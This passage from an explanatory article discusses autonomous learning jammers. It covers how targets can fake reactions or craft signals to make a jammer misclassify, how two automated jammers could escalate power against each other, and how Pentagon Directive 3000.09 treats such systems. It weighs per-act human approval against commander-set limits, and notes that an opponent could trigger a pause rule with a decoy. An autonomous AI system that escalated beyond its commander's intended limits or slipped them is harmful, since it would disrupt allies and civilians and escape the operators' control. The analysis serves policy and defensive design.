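| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 40% | 44% | 52% | The jammer prefers B |

A jammer that makes ten attempts in the time its rival makes one, but judges only 60% of them correctly, would still take three times as long to learn if the rival has perfect feedback. If the target fakes its reactions well enough that the jammer judges fewer than half of its attempts correctly, the jammer settles on the worse technique, and it does so sooner if it makes attempts faster.

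The target can usually judge how well the jamming is working better than the jammer can, because it sees its own acknowledgements or radar track. If both sides learn equally fast, this should favour the side being jammed. However, this is an inference from how the systems work, and no public test has put two fielded learners against each other.

### When the response is wrong

Most of the errors discussed so far waste the jammer's power or leave a target unjammed. A wrong response might also disrupt an ally's radio or a civilian aircraft's link to its control tower, and an enemy might cause this on purpose.

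In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego's office (2026) published a request in which he asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire from autonomous systems. He also asked whether it had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents that would undermine American basing and overflight rights. A crafted signal could conceivably cause such an incident. If it led an American jammer to disrupt a host country's air traffic, the political damage could far outweigh the lost transmissions.

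That attack is harder than simple evasion because the deceiving side needs one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. A list of protected frequencies would also block it, if the jammer were barred from jamming them regardless of its classifier's output. But an enemy who knew the list could put its own traffic on those frequencies.

Jamming also lets direction-finding receivers elsewhere locate the jammer, so a decoy that provokes jamming can succeed even if the jammer aims perfectly.

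Two automated systems could also escalate in response to each other. Suppose two jammers 30 km apart each classify interference as an attack and respond by increasing their power. A signal travels between them in 0.1 milliseconds. If each side needs 8.5 milliseconds of recording to classify a signal, as the drone detectors that Gazit and colleagues attacked did, a full exchange takes about 17 milliseconds. If each side starts at 1 watt and doubles its power at every exchange, both pass a kilowatt after ten exchanges, or about 0.17 seconds. The two jammers could complete more than 10,000 exchanges in the three minutes that the targeting decision took at the exercise in Morocco.

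The power would soon reach the equipment's limit. The greater danger is that an officer who finds an early-warning radar jammed at full power can't easily tell a deliberate attack from two programs reacting to each other, and in a crisis may assume it was deliberate. This sequence is hypothetical, and real rules for responding would probably be less crude than doubling the power.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

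The Department of Defense sets American policy on such systems in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers "non-kinetic" as well as kinetic force and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A jammer that picks its own targets appears to fit that definition. Warning receivers such as CADS probably don't, since the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

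Department of Defense policy requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The 2023 version omits the example but keeps the exemption, so many autonomous jammers would seem to qualify.

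Under the directive's flow chart, this exemption covers only weapons whose force is entirely non-lethal and non-kinetic, so a drone that both jams and carries explosives would not qualify for it. It is also unclear whether jamming counts as non-lethal when it could foreseeably bring down an aircraft. The phrase "some forms" in the old version suggests that the drafters did not mean to exempt everything.

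An exempt jammer doesn't need the senior review, but the rest of the directive still applies. Its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military services must test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and must design its AI to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". If it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

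None of this requires a person to approve each act of jamming. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop". The 2023 standard of "appropriate" judgement allows the same latitude.

The directive fits a frozen model better than one that learns in flight. It requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram an AI system on new data, and appropriate testing of any later change to a system in service. A team that updates a model between flights can try to meet both requirements. A jammer that retrains itself every few minutes changes faster than testers can examine it, and the directive does not specify whether each new set of learned values counts as a change to the system. Testers could instead approve the learning method and the limits within which it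 operates, but they would then be vouching for models that do not exist yet.

These provisions may already be out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by early September. It argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of overhauling them. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could compress testing or curtail human judgement over the use of force. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

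### Human approval at this speed

The first argument against having an operator approve each response is the delay. If approving a jamming signal takes two seconds, a radar sending a thousand pulses per second will have sent 2,000 by then and may have changed frequency after every one. Approval also requires a working link to the operator, which jamming may have cut. A drone that requests approval by radio reveals its position with each request.

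Lauren Barnes of L3Harris calls electronic warfare "uniquely suited for autonomy" because speed and scale are decisive. Her company sells such systems, but her point about speed is valid regardless. Jamming is also easier to undo than a missile strike because the interference ends when the transmitter stops, though the consequences may last longer if an aircraft has lost its navigation or an ambulance crew its radio.

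But people often have information that the software lacks. Andrle knew he was looking at an SA-20 when his aircraft could not identify it. A person can also notice that a signal seems suspiciously well placed to provoke a response, and remains answerable for the decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard's human rights clinic urged the United States to make its weapons reviews transparent, limit waivers and work for a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. Limits on waivers would hardly affect jammers that qualify for the exemption, because they can skip the senior review without a waiver.

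Human approval protects against deception only if the person has information that the classifier lacks. An operator who sees only the label "hostile radar, 97%" will usually approve the jamming, fooled by the same crafted signal as the classifier. Andrle's advantage came from intelligence reports, which a designer could also feed to the software.

A more workable arrangement is for people to approve limits before the mission and let the system choose within them. A commander could set the frequencies, area, time and maximum power, and forbid jamming in bands used by civilians or allies. This fits the directive's requirement that a system stay within the commander's intended time and area. The system can still decide in milliseconds, and the limits prevent the worst errors as long as separate software enforces them and the learned model cannot change them.

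The limits could include a rule against runaway exchanges, such as a pause after the third increase in power until an operator reviews the situation. That would stop the two jammers in the earlier example within about 0.05 seconds. But an opponent who discovered the rule could use a decoy to provoke three increases, then transmit freely until the operator responded. The opponent would gain less from this trick if the jammer kept up moderate, steady jamming during the pause instead of going silent.
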